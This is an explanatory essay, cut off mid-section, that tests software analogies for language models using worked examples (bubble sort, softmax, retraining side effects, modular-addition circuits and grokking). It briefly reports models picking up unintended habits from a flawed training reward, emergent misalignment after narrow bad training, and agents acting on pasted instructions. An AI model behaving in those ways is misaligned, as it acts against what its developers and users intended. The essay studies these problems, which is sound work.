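# Are software analogies apt for explaining what large language models can do?

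## The comparison and the argument built on it

Large language models are the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), a University of Edinburgh introduction, defines a large language model as a system that takes some text and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The model produces essays, translations and computer code by repeating this operation.

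Language models work by arithmetic and run on ordinary computers, so people often explain them by comparing them with ordinary software, such as a sorting program, a calculator, a weather simulation or Google Maps. Ordinary software here means programs whose behaviour people specified by writing the instructions. Some writers go on to argue that a language model can do only what its makers built it to do, just as a sorting program only ever sorts, however often someone runs it and however fast the computer is. They conclude that fears of surprising or dangerous behaviour rest on a misunderstanding.

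### Sorting three numbers

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. One example is bubble sort, which many computer science students learn early. It goes through a list of numbers from left to right, comparing each number with its right-hand neighbour and swapping the two if the left one is larger. It repeats this until it completes a pass without a swap.

For the list 3, 1, 2 the run looks like this:

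- First pass, first pair: 3 is larger than 1, so they swap. The list is now 1, 3, 2.
- First pass, second pair: 3 is larger than 2, so they swap. The list is now 1, 2, 3.
- Second pass: 1 and 2 stay where they are, then 2 and 3 stay where they are. The pass contained no swap, so the procedure stops.

That makes four comparisons and two swaps. The numbers were in order after the second comparison, but the procedure stops only after a full pass without a swap, so it needs the second pass.

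A programmer wrote every step of this sorting procedure. It is deterministic, so the same list always leads to the same swaps and result. Anyone can define a correct result in advance (the same numbers, none lost or added, in ascending order), and a mathematician can prove that the procedure produces it for every list. A longer list takes more comparisons and a faster computer takes less time, but the output is still a sorted list.

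### One step of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) give exact pseudocode for the transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and related models. They also explain why designers use pieces of words. Splitting text into single characters makes sequences very long; for example, "My grandma makes the best apple pie." becomes 36 tokens. Using whole words requires a very large vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle new words. The usual compromise is a vocabulary of frequent segments such as "ing" and "pre", common short words, and single characters.

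Suppose that the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and that only three tokens can follow: "sofa", "roof" and "moon". (A real model scores every token in a vocabulary of many thousands.) The network turns the input tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through layer after layer of multiplication and addition with simple nonlinear functions in between, and ends with one score for each candidate. Let the scores be 2 for "sofa", 1 for "roof" and 0 for "moon"; these are made-up values. A formula with the name softmax turns scores into probabilities:

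pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "sofa" gets 66.5%, "roof" 24.5% and "moon" 9.0%.

The next step is to pick a token, and *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the two standard ways to do it: take the token with the highest score, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Taking the highest score always yields "sofa", while drawing at random yields "moon" about once in eleven draws.

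A setting called temperature changes the odds. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) gives a formula in which the software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. The results for the cat sentence are as follows:

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
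| sofa | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| roof | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| moon | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Real models behave the same way. In an example from *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive visualisation of a working model, the top candidate, "visualize", has a probability of about 73% at a low temperature and about 22% at a higher one.

The random draw does little to set language models apart from bubble sort. Software normally generates random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, and the same starting number gives the same draws. Chance can also be removed altogether by always taking the top-scoring token. Randomness is therefore a weak objection to the claim that a language model is a fixed procedure.

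Once a token has been chosen, it is added to the input. "The cat slept on the sofa" goes back into the network, which computes new scores for the next token. This loop is called autoregressive decoding. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, formally describes a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over tokens, which becomes a function from one sequence to another when combined with a sampling method and a stopping rule. The context window, which is the stretch of text the network can take into account at one time, limits the loop. For a chatbot, it holds both the user's words and the model's answer so far.

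The example didn't explain where its scores came from, but in a real model they depend on the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies at each layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically to reduce errors on data or to raise a reward, so nobody enters them by hand. A University of Illinois course text shows how little preparation the data needs. A web page with an error message ("Error 403 Unauthorized", followed by a request to log in) breaks into 15 tokens, which supply 15 training inputs, each with its own objective.

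The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the training text went on with "sofa", the error in the cat example is 0.41. If it went on with "roof", the error is 1.41. Training software then computes, for every weight, in which direction a small change would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little that way:

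new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error

Here η is the size of the step. After a correction for "roof", the model would give "roof" a slightly higher probability in the same sentence. Training repeats this over enormous amounts of text, and the software may then run further rounds that adjust the weights towards answers people prefer.

Running a trained model on an input is called inference. It normally leaves the weights unchanged, in which case they are described as frozen. Choosing between the sofa and the roof involved only inference.

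Phuong and Hutter describe a GPT-style model, including its training and inference, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode, which makes the model look similar to bubble sort. But the pseudocode doesn't specify the weights, so it describes both a network with random weights, which produces gibberish, and a trained one that answers questions.

### The argument in four premises

No single author states the full argument. The version here is a reconstruction from several writers' work, and some of them would reject parts of it.

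1. A language model is a program in the same sense as a sorting program.
2. Simple, deterministic rules can produce only limited behaviour.
3. A fixed program gains no new abilities.
4. A bigger or faster version of a program does the same thing, only more of it.

Conclusion: a language model will do nothing beyond what its makers built it to do.

The first premise implies that whatever is true of ordinary programs is also true of language models. *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the reverse engineering and mathematics blog ADD / XOR / ROL, states the premise most plainly, describing a language model as "just MatMul with interspersed nonlinearities". MatMul is matrix multiplication, and the nonlinearities are the simple functions between the multiplications. The description is accurate for the computation in the cat example. But the words "in the same sense" make the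 premise a stronger claim, because two programs can run on the same kind of arithmetic and still differ in where their behaviour comes from.

Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, defended something like the second premise in Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021). He starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape, a set of symbols and, by his count, five simple operations. He writes that every real computer can do only what a Turing machine can do. He also argues that people can always fully understand how a Turing machine works, because its parts and their interactions are straightforward. Holloway then applies what he calls the Lovelace test, under which a system is smart only if it can produce unexpected output even after someone knows all its components and how they interact. He concludes that no Turing machine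 passes, so no computer, including a quantum computer, will ever be smart.

This argument depends mostly on an inference from the parts to the whole. Understanding each comparison in bubble sort does amount to understanding the run when there are three numbers and four comparisons. Holloway offers no reason, beyond the simplicity of the steps, why the same should hold for a program that takes billions of them. His argument also applies to more than computers. He holds that a Turing machine can model every physical process and that nothing a Turing machine can model is smart, so a purely physical brain is not smart either. Readers who think human thought is more than physical can accept that conclusion, but it gives everyone else a reason to doubt his test for what counts as smart.

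A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar objection to the blog post in a discussion titled *A non anthropomorphized view of LLMs*. The commenter argued that physics also describes a brain as a mapping from one long list of numbers to another, and that such functions "can do an awful lot". The commenter allowed that there may be good reasons to think language models are far from human-like intelligence, but said that their being mathematical functions is not one of them.

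Everyday experience supports the third premise. Bubble sort is no better at anything after its millionth run than after its first, and a language model with frozen weights appears to be in the same position. The economics blogger Noah Smith relied on this intuition in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He wrote that language models could not play Go or make art, and that people who wanted a system for such tasks had to bring in engineers to implement a different model. His examples describe the systems of that year. The general claim holds if an ability is a property of the weights alone, because the weights are frozen. But if an ability belongs to the weights together with the text in the context window, new text might bring out abilities that earlier text did not.

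The clearest statement of the fourth premise predates ChatGPT. In *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, Marks (2018) describes a man who buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound, drives them to market and sells them at one dollar a pound. His accountant advises him to get a bigger truck. Marks argues that a bigger computer is like the bigger truck, because "all computers can really do is calculate", and in principle the machine that Turing described in the 1930s could do anything that today's fastest computers do. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021) adds a numerical example. The world's fastest computer tries to solve x + 2 = 5 by testing only negative numbers, so extra speed will never help it, while a pocket calculator that counts up from 0 reaches 3 on its fourth attempt.

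Both examples are sound. The man loses a dollar on every pound because of the prices, which no truck can change, and a search among negative numbers cannot turn up a positive one. But each story assumes from the start an obstacle that does not depend on size. Whether language models face such an obstacle is the question in dispute, so the stories illustrate the fourth premise without giving evidence for it. The premise does get some support from GPT-3, which, according to Phuong and Hutter, has the same design as GPT-2 apart from its size and a change that lets each token draw on only part of the context. However, the larger model also has different weights, learned in its own training, whereas a faster computer running bubble sort runs the identical program.

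### What "built to do" means in the conclusion

The mathematician and economist Michael Edesess draws this conclusion in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’* (2026), where he discusses the best-known case of a chatbot behaving strangely. When Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its dark desires, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose rang Microsoft, but the company could not explain what had happened. Edesess argues that the chatbot had learned from text like published romance novels, which are full of such passages, and produced a likely continuation of the prompt. In his view, it was "merely doing what it was programmed to do", and chatbot responses are predictable and not inherently dangerous.

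The explanation may well be right, but "what it was programmed to do" can mean two things. It can mean producing likely continuations of text. In that sense the conclusion is true of every possible output, since a love letter, a correct proof and a working computer virus are each a likely continuation of some prompt. It can also mean behaving as the makers intended. In that sense the conclusion would be reassuring, but the Bing episode counts against it, because the makers had not planned for the declaration of love and could not account for it. Edesess's point about romance novels supports the first meaning, while his reassurance needs the second. His word "predictable" raises a similar difficulty, since he identified the source of the reply after it had appeared and did not predict it beforehand.

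The second premise contains the same ambiguity. Everything a computer does is limited in some way, if only by memory and time. But the conclusion follows only if "limited" means limited to what the makers foresaw, which is a far stronger claim.

### Mixed positions

People can accept some of the premises and reject others. ADD / XOR / ROL describes a model as matrix multiplication and expects its abilities to keep growing. David Manheim rejects the first premise in *AI is not software*. He argues that people use software to create and run an AI system, but the system is a different type of thing. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agrees that a model is a mathematical function but denies that this limits it.

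The computer scientist Walid Saba offers the most instructive mix of these views. In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine, he agrees that a language model "only computes multiplication and weighted addition" and calls talk of an existential threat silly. But he also writes that models have passed some threshold of scale at which their capabilities improved in kind, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a bigger version only does more of the same. He bases his verdict on a different argument, about truth and planning. Refuting one of the four premises would therefore remove a reason for the conclusion without showing the conclusion to be false, and a defender of it may have other reasons.

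### Explaining, predicting and judging danger

Writers put the software comparison to three uses, and it can succeed in one and fail in another.

One use of the comparison is to explain how a language model works. A newcomer who has followed the swaps in bubble sort and the percentages for "sofa" and "roof" knows that a chatbot produces its reply in definite steps, one token at a time, and has less reason to imagine a person inside the machine. ADD / XOR / ROL is mainly concerned with this use and complains about intelligent people who credit matrix multiplication with almost magical human-like powers. This kind of explanation is easy to check against the pseudocode.

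The comparison can also be used to predict what a model can do, which is how Marks and Holloway use it. A description of bubble sort's steps is enough to prove that it sorts every list. But nobody can tell from 50 lines of transformer pseudocode whether a particular model translates French or finds errors in a contract. That depends on the weights and the input, so someone has to run the model to find out. A prediction based on the comparison is therefore a hypothesis that tests of the model can contradict.

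The third use of the comparison is to judge whether a model is dangerous. This requires further premises, because danger also depends on who uses the system and what it has access to. Smith's essay shows how much the conclusion can depend on these premises. He wrote in 2023 that language models cannot get into a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". The condition is fair, and developers set about meeting it. A year later, Schlangen listed tool use, in which a model's output triggers a call to another program, among ordinary practices. A model that uses tools still produces only text, but that text has effects outside the conversation.

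Saba's argument about planning has a different gap. He reasons that an entity that sets out to cause harm must divide its plan into subgoals and know that each is complete before moving to the next, which requires being able to tell what is true. He concludes that a language model is harmless on its own, because it only multiplies and adds and so cannot tell what is true. But bubble sort also consists only of simple operations, and it can reliably test whether its task is complete without having any beliefs: if a pass makes no swaps, the list is in order and the procedure stops. Language models may be bad at checking their own progress, but experiments would have to show this, because it does not follow from the simplicity of their arithmetic.

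## Whether a language model is software

The first premise is that a language model is a program in the same sense that a sorting program is. Nobody in the dispute denies that computers run language models by carrying out ordinary instructions. The participants disagree about whether those instructions explain what a model does, and whether calling it software leads people to expect the wrong things of it.

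### Written and learned behaviour

In *AI is not software*, Manheim contrasts generative AI with ordinary software, where someone with the source code can change the instructions if a program misbehaves. Developers of generative AI also write code, but they use it to run training. They choose a network structure and a body of data, from which the training algorithm "grows" a large probability model. The result is a set of numbers that "no human has directly chosen, or even seen".

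A chatbot therefore depends on training and inference code that people wrote, and on weights that training produced. In bubble sort, moving the larger number to the right is written behaviour, because a programmer wrote a line of code to do it. A language model's preference for "sofa" over "moon" in the sentence about the cat is learned behaviour, because it came from training and no line of the model's code mentions sofas.

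"Grown, not built" is a common slogan for this difference. It is accurate in that developers set up the conditions for a model and then examine the result. It is an exaggeration if readers take it to mean that developers have little influence. They choose the data, the size of the network and the errors or rewards that drive training, and they can retrain the model with different choices.

Manheim adds that developers test and repair models differently from software. They have no list of requested features to check a new model against, so they try it on benchmarks meant for humans or judge its outputs by rough standards. If they dislike what they find, they usually train the model further or change the prompt, and leave the original data and training algorithm alone. He compares the model to a video conference, which also runs on a computer. A meeting can go badly even when the software works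 perfectly, and the remedy is to talk to the participants.

### Objections to dropping the word

Manheim wrote that a computer running a model isn't executing code that produces the output. A commenter on *AI is not software* answered that it is "quite literally executing code", down to the function that supplies the random numbers. The commenter is right, because each multiplication in the cat example is an instruction that a processor carries out. But a narrower version of Manheim's claim holds, since the inference code alone, like the transformer pseudocode, cannot explain why one model prefers "sofa".

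Other commenters pointed out that most software combines instructions with data. A video game, for example, includes its images. A developer could also write every weight into the inference program as a constant, which would make the weights part of the code without changing the output. One commenter thought Manheim understated what weights do when he compared them to wedding photographs. Both are stored numbers, but people look at a photograph, whereas they run weights on an input to get an output, as they do with a program.

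It would be awkward to say that a program isn't software because it uses learned weights. The chess program Stockfish originally evaluated positions by rules that people had written. Version 12 added a neural network, and version 16 removed the hand-written evaluation. Throughout, the program took in a position and returned a move, and hardly anyone would say that it stopped being software. A program can also be software if its output is unpredictable. People wrote the equations in weather simulations, but nobody can work out next Tuesday's forecast by reading the code.

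The most helpful reply accepted that a language model is software but questioned how useful the word is. According to this commenter, an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. Code-level repairs sometimes work on AI, as when engineers stop a training run from becoming unstable, and chemical treatments sometimes work on people. But code seldom explains why a model gave a particular answer, just as chemistry seldom explains why a person took a particular job. Another commenter imagined a hardware enthusiast who insists that software is only hardware in a certain state. The enthusiast would be correct, but would have had no way to foresee that programming would become a profession.

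Manheim welcomed the chemistry comparison but wasn't sure that a difference in levels of description was quite his point. He sees the weights as a separate artefact from the software that multiplies them. One critical commenter also had a practical reason for keeping the word "software". In their experience, people who hear that AI is software talk about concrete faults that someone might fix, while those who hear that it isn't drift into "dorm room philosophy debates".

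The first premise is therefore true if software means whatever instructions and data a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. But the comparison with a sorting program supports the argument's conclusion only if people wrote the model's behaviour as they wrote the swaps in bubble sort, and they did not.

### Software 2.0 and Software 3.0

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, kept the word "software" but changed its meaning. In *Software 2.0*, published in November 2017, he calls explicit instructions written by a programmer "Software 1.0". In Software 2.0, people state a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and write the network's architecture, a rough skeleton that limits the range of possible programs. Training then searches that range for a program that works.

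Karpathy matched the parts of this process with those of ordinary programming. The dataset and the architecture correspond to source code, training corresponds to compiling, and the finished network corresponds to the binary, the file that a computer runs. The comparison explains why so much of AI developers' work is collecting and cleaning data. But a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, so a programmer can read the source and know what the binary will do. A dataset specifies the desired output only for the examples it contains. Two training runs that start from different random weights can produce networks that agree on nearly all of those examples and differ elsewhere.

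Karpathy acknowledged drawbacks. He expected that developers in many fields would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't. He also warned that networks could "silently fail", for instance by picking up biases from data too large to examine properly.

Karpathy added a third kind of software in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School in June 2025. His example was deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. A programmer can write rules for this in Python, which is Software 1.0, or train a network on labelled examples, which is Software 2.0. In Software 3.0, someone gives a language model a prompt in English with a few examples. He described earlier neural networks as more or less fixed-function computers, like an image recogniser that only sorts pictures into categories. He regards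 large language models as a new kind of computer that is programmed with prompts.

In a 2026 conversation that he published with his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy described the model as an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out. His example was installing a tool called OpenClaw. An installer is normally a script, which becomes very complicated if it has to cover many kinds of computer. OpenClaw's developers instead supplied a block of text for users to paste into an AI agent, which examines the computer and deals with errors as they come up.

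Karpathy expects the newer kinds of software to take over work from the older ones. He recalled that engineers at Tesla deleted hand-written code as neural networks took over tasks such as combining the images from a car's cameras. But he also advised his audience to become fluent in all three kinds, because each has advantages and drawbacks. A chatbot combines all three, since hand-written inference code runs learned weights on a user's prompt.

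In Karpathy's usage, a language model is clearly software, but this gives little support to the first premise. "The program" can now mean the inference code, the weights or the prompt, and the user writes the prompt after the makers have finished their work. If prompts do act as programs, which experiments have to establish, the makers cannot have written everything the system will run.

### Where faults lie and how people find them

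Boyd Kane, who posts as beyarkay, considers what the public has learned about bugs. His *Beliefs that are true for regular software* (2025) lists beliefs that serve people well with ordinary programs but mislead them about AI. He concedes in a note that his statements about ordinary programs do not hold for distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, or for systems that depend on human procedures.

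One of these beliefs is that faults come from mistakes in the code. This is largely true of ordinary software, but adequate code can also become faulty when its use changes. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) gives the example of code that helped determine which network a mobile phone was on, for billing. Developers reused it for navigation and then for finding lost phones, and people went on to use it to find stolen phones, where a thief might have switched off the finder. The later uses exposed bugs that had never surfaced.

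A language model can behave badly even when its inference code is flawless. Kane attributes most bad behaviour to the training data, which nobody can check in full. He calculates that FineWeb, a popular dataset of about 11.25 trillion words, would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. Training rewards can also cause bad behaviour, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

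According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the other settings combined. The fault went back to a human decision, since someone at OpenAI had set up the reward, but nobody had decided that the model should talk about goblins.

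Kane also believes that careful people can find a bug by reading the code. This is hard in distributed systems. Suppose a bank account holds £100 and two servers each receive a request to withdraw £80. Each server reads the balance, confirms that it covers the withdrawal, pays out and records the new balance. If both read the balance before either records a change, the bank pays out £160. The code on each server looks correct on its own, the error appears only with unlucky timing, and a rerun may not reproduce it. Engineers can spend weeks on such a fault, but once they have found the order of events, they can write it down and anyone can check that it leads to the error.

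Kane considers it basically impossible to work out which parts of a model's training data caused a behaviour. The goblin case suggests that this is too strong, since OpenAI did find a cause. But the search was harder than usual. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up in a falling test score and can be traced to a specific change. The goblin habit "crept in subtly" and became hard to miss only over several generations of models. The investigators also had some luck, because they could count a distinctive word and one setting accounted for most of its uses. A slight tendency to flatter users, or to misjudge one kind of legal question, has no sign that is as easy to count. OpenAI also identified one incentive in training, which is less specific than a list of the examples responsible.

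### Whether repairs last and specifications hold

People also expect a repaired bug to stay repaired. In ordinary software this takes work, and Kane reminds programmers to write tests that catch old bugs if they return. In a discussion of his essay on the forum Hacker News, one reader thought that programs improve as they accumulate fixes and tests, and another replied that age doesn't guarantee reliability without good developers to maintain the code. Both can be right about different programs. In either case, a programmer repairing ordinary code can see which line changed and look up what else depends on it.

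Retraining works differently, as a very small model shows. Suppose a program adds up a learned weight for each word in a film review and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. The weights are 1 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −2 for "not". The program wrongly treats "not bad" as negative, so its developers train it on that phrase alone. Training raises the weights of both words equally, here by 2.5 each.

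| Review | Correct answer | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | 1 | 1 |
| bad | negative | −2 | 0.5 |
| not good | negative | −1 | 1.5 |
| not bad | positive | −4 | 1 |

The retraining corrects one answer but makes two correct answers wrong. A programmer with hand-written rules could have added an exception for "not bad" without affecting the other reviews. Developers avoid the simplest form of this problem by mixing old examples into the new training, and a large network has room to learn the exception. But changing its weights still affects many inputs, and nobody can check every input afterwards.

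Research on large models has found much stranger side effects. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, the director of TruthfulAI, discusses emergent misalignment. Developers train a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and it then behaves badly in unrelated ways too. Stronger models are more prone to this. According to The Decoder, a feedback loop in training also spread the goblin habit from the Nerdy personality to others. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

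Developers can change any weight in a model directly, as a programmer edits a line of code. To do this instead of retraining, they need to know which weights to change and what else depends on them, which is difficult. Karpathy remarked in *Software 2.0* that "coding directly in weights is kind of hard (I tried)", and he was writing about networks with millions of weights, far smaller than today's language models. Research into how models work internally may make this easier, depending on what it finds.

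Kane's last belief is that developers can write software to meet a specification. With ordinary software they often fall short, and few programs come with a proof like the one for bubble sort, but they can at least write code for each requirement. Kane says that developers of models know how to meet narrow, testable requirements, such as producing English, but not how to guarantee a general one, such as never advising a user to commit a crime.

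A commenter on *AI is not software* objected that engineers do write tests for models. They fix the temperature and random seed and check the output, and a benchmark is a kind of statistical test. This is correct, but such tests support only a limited conclusion. Suppose testers try 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and see no failures. The true failure rate could still be 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million prompts a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 failures. This estimate also holds only if future prompts resemble the tested ones, which they won't if someone is trying to make the model fail.

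### Which expectations carry over

Much of what people know about operating ordinary software applies directly to language models. Operators can copy a model exactly, stop it, return to an earlier version, record what it does and limit which files it can reach. They can also predict how much computation it will need. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy listed as an advantage that every pass through a typical network takes the same amount of arithmetic. For a language model, that amount is fixed for a given length of input. An engineer can therefore predict quite accurately how long the model will take to produce the next token without knowing which token it will be.

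The practice of building reliable systems from unreliable parts also applies to AI models, with a qualification. A commenter on *AI is not software* described a vehicle with two steering motors. If each motor fails on one drive in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one drive in 100 million. The commenter proposed likewise treating AI models as components inside a hand-written control program. Engineers can measure how reliable a model's confidence is, check whether the current input resembles the training data and estimate how harmful an error would be. The control program can then apply the brakes when the risk is too high.

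However, the calculation for the motors depends on their failing independently. Two copies of one model given the same picture will make the same mistake, so the second copy adds no protection. The commenter preferred arrangements like the one the driver-assistance company Mobileye describes, in which three models work from three separate sets of sensor readings. Manheim answered that these methods would suit a factory just as well, so they don't show that a model is software. He also said that a system that constrains a model doesn't make the model itself controlled.

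The commenter's argument is strong for narrow tasks in which a simple program can recognise danger and has a safe action to take. It depends on engineers building such restrictions. The commenter could not see how a competent engineer would let unfiltered messages reach a model with real authority, but in the installation Karpathy described in 2026, users paste a block of text into an agent and let it act on their computers.

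People cannot expect a model's makers to list everything it does. The makers of a calculator can list its functions because they put them there. Kane observes that users often discover abilities months after a model's release, such as working out where a photograph was taken, and that a harmful ability could go unnoticed in the same way.

Language models also change expectations about which tasks computers can take over. Karpathy wrote in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post, that ordinary software easily automates what people can specify, while trained networks easily automate what people can verify. Training works best if a model can start a task afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics problems with known answers meet these conditions, and tasks that call for strategy or common sense meet them less well. So the difficulty of writing down a procedure,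 which used to keep a task from being automated, is no longer a good guide to whether a model will learn it.

According to a commentary from the publisher O'Reilly, verification might prove harder than training the models. The goblins are a small example. OpenAI's reward, an automatic check on the quality of answers, scored creature metaphors highly. Developers who train a model against a check therefore have to test the check as well as the model.

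## The procedures found inside trained networks

Arithmetic is a good test case because the answers are easy to check and there are several ways to reach them. If a model learns to add without anyone specifying a method, its weights might hold a general procedure, a store of memorised sums, or something in between. A network with a general procedure would resemble an ordinary program, except that the procedure came from training, while one that had only memorised sums would fail on any sum missing from its training data.

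### How researchers find and test a circuit

A circuit is part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, it consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position. Each neuron has an activation, a value that measures how strongly it responds to the input. Unlike the frozen weights, activations change from one input to the next.

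To find out which parts matter, researchers change activations and watch the output. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four language models, including Meta's Llama3-8B. One of their examples works as follows:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save all its activations.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", which it normally completes with 158.
3. During this second run, replace the activation of one component with the value saved from the first run.
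4. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38, the answer to the other problem, rises.

The researchers combined the two changes into one number:

effect = ½ × [(new P(38) − old P(38)) / old P(38) + (old P(158) − new P(158)) / new P(158)]

Suppose the replacement raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40%. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A component that has nothing to do with the answer has an effect near zero. Repeating the experiment for every component over many problems shows where the network does the arithmetic.

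The researchers also tested whether the circuit they found was enough on its own. They kept it intact and replaced every other activation with its average over many arithmetic problems, which removed whatever was specific to the problem being solved. The circuit in Llama3-8B preserved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

Researchers can also remove a part and see whether the model fails, but this test can mislead. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how heads in later layers compensate when researchers suppress one of these heads. So removing a part may change nothing even if the model normally uses it.

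### A network that adds by turning circles

The most complete account of a learned procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Here the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems, and the network trained on 30% of them.

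A programmer would write this as an addition followed by a remainder. The network learned to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. In the simplest version, each number is 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees further round than the last, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same point on the circle as 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. The remainder needs no separate calculation, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

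The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry. If w is the angle of one step, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar formula gives the sine. From these two values, the network computes a score for every candidate answer c:

score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine peaks at 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer scores highest. But with steps this small, the margin is tiny. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network widens the margin by using several circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, and adding the scores. The table shows the result for three candidates, with the simplification that every circle counts equally.

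| Candidate | Step 14 | Step 35 | Step 41 | Step 42 | Step 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 45 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 37, on the circle with step 14, because it is 8 too high and 8 × 14 = 112, nearly a full turn of 113. On the circle with step 35, however, 45 is almost opposite 37. Only 37 scores well on all five circles.

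Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. They then replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas that the explanation predicts. The error rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. This comes close to what people expect from reading source code, since the researchers could write down what the network computes and substitute their version for the original. They could also check every answer, because there were only 12,769 possible inputs.

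### The delayed jump from memorising to generalising

The network took time to learn this method. It soon answered all its training problems correctly but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new problems climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. According to Queloz and Beckmann, it was discovered because a researcher went on holiday and left a model training.

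Nanda and colleagues found that the apparently sudden jump came from gradual changes inside the network. They measured how well the network did at each stage using only the five circles, and how well it did on the training problems without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training problems and did not use the circles. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the circles, although its visible performance hardly changed. The memorised answers then faded between passes 9,400 and 14,000, and accuracy on new problems rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, explains that interference from the memorised answers had been hampering the general method until then.

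The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights, so that only those that help reduce the error stay large. The circle method solves the problems with smaller weights than memorisation needs. In their experiments, grokking did not occur without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simplicity. The delay disappeared when the network had enough training data.

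People chose the data and the weight decay, but not the circles. The training code was the same before and after the jump, so reading it would not have revealed which method the network was using. Someone who tested the network on new problems after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it couldn't generalise, even though most of the general method was already in place.

Other small networks have learned different procedures. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds multi-digit numbers. It processes the digits in parallel, using different methods for different positions. The researchers understood the procedure well enough to identify a rare kind of sum that the model did badly on and explain why. Explanations this complete are harder to get for other tasks, even closely related ones. *Towards Empirical Interpretation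 of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some operations in modular arithmetic have no known formula to look for.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A commercial language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else, so it might be less likely to learn a neat method for addition than a network trained only on addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

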